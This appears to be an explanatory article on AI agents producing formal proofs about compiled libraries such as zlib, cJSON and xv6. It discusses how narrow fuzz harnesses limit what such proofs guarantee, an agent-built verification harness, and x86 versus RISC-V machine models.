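A program can be useless without crashing. A theorem that cJSON doesn't crash would hold even if cJSON ignored its input and always returned an empty list. Such a theorem usually doesn't rule out logic bugs either.

Some fuzz harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original. A proof that this assertion never fails gives nearly the same guarantee as lean-zip's main theorem. Unlike that theorem, the proof applies to the compiled program, but it covers only inputs below 64 MB and the compression settings in the harness.

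OpenNET also reports a stronger proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for zlib data. The standard describes a short header, the compressed data and a checksum for detecting damage. A proof against the standard rules out functions that return their input unchanged, which a round-trip theorem allows. It is also more useful in practice, because one program often compresses a file and another decompresses it.

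Someone still has to translate the standard from English into a formal statement. RFC 1950 is a good place to start because programmers have used it since 1996 and have had time to find anything unclear in it. Most libraries have only their documentation, which may omit details or not match the code.

### One harness doesn't cover a whole library

Lim and colleagues, whose group has worked on fuzzing for a decade, object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications at all. A harness has to feed random bytes to a library efficiently, so it usually makes one fixed series of calls.

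In the stream library, for example, Claude could prove that its harness never goes wrong, but a programmer who reads a stream in two parts, as many programs do, can still run into the bug. Labeling the library "verified" would be misleading even though the proof is valid.

To see how much the harnesses leave out, the group examined 29 of the 32 subjects with published proofs. They calculated the percentage of each library's public functions that appear in its harness. The average was 22.1%. It was 58.0% for zlib, 30.3% for the compression library zstd and 6.5% for cJSON.

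These percentages don't measure how much code the proofs cover, because a harness that calls only the main JSON-reading function can still run much of a library's internal code. A harness can also call every function and still miss a bug. The stream harness calls all three of its library's functions but misses the bug because it never reads twice.

The group's alternative is a verification harness, which treats the input bytes as a list of library calls to make. One byte might determine whether the harness opens, reads or closes a stream, and the next might set how much it reads. The harness skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as a read from a closed stream, because a crash from such a call would be the caller's fault. A single theorem about this harness would cover a vast number of ways to use the library.

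AI agents write these harnesses in four stages:

1. A main agent reads the code and documentation and collects the library's rules.
2. A second agent writes a harness and improves it until it reaches the functions it should.
3. A third agent writes the rules about the order of calls in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "after a close, no read until the next open".
4. A final step checks that the harness and those statements agree.

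The resulting harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average. The researchers reviewed them by hand and didn't have to rewrite any.

The researchers describe a proof about such a harness as covering every well-behaved program that uses the library. Their own example covers fewer programs. It stores the length of each stream in one byte, so it never opens a stream longer than 255 bytes. It also keeps only one stream open at a time, although they criticise the fuzz harness for leaving out programs that have several open. A bug that needs a longer stream, or two streams open at once, would escape this proof as well. Both problems are fairly easy to fix, but they show that a better harness still needs careful review.

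Proving anything about these harnesses is the bigger difficulty, and Lim and colleagues leave it as a challenge for others. When the series of calls is fixed, the prover can follow the program from start to finish and determine the library's state at each point. When a harness can make any number of calls in any legal order, the prover needs an invariant that holds after every call. For the stream library, the invariant is that `pos` never exceeds `total`. In the earlier example, the faulty function breaks this invariant on the second read, when `pos` reaches 80 in a stream of 64 bytes.

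Proofs about real libraries need much more complicated invariants, about data structures spread through memory and which part of the program may change them. Compiling also removes much of the information that would help, such as variable names and types. Lim and colleagues suggest that a prover may have to recover some of this information from the source code.

Their harnesses are already useful without any proofs. When the group tested the libraries with them, new bugs appeared.

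### From a model of a computer to a real one

The theorems also depend on the model of the computer, which covers single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file. Many real programs run several threads, and the model excludes bugs that depend on their timing. Most people also run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors instead of RISC-V, and load the C library separately when the program starts.

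Two companies, Zellic and V12, have begun to deal with the processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a model of 64-bit x86 programs in Lean, which the companies started building in mid-September and published on 30 October. One of their proofs covers a program's run from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind for an x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

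Before even a simple C program reaches its own code, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the simpler C library in the RISC-V project. At this stage glibc calls functions such as `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The musl version of `strcmp` has 14 instructions with four branches. glibc picks a version tuned to the processor, and the one that Zellic and V12 had to handle has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

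The x86 theorem assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, and guarantees how a run ends only if the run reaches the program's own code. The model still doesn't cover threads or separately loaded libraries. The project has published proofs about only a few programs, so it doesn't yet show that proofs on x86 can reach the scale of the RISC-V work.

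TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system that also generates proofs about the machine code that compilers produce.

The xv6 project addresses a different assumption, about how the operating system behaves. Its proof covers the compiled code of both the kernel and a program running on it, rather than relying on a model of the kernel. The agents found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in Sail's model of the RISC-V processor. The proof relies on that processor model being correct, so a valid theorem can still be wrong about the real processor.
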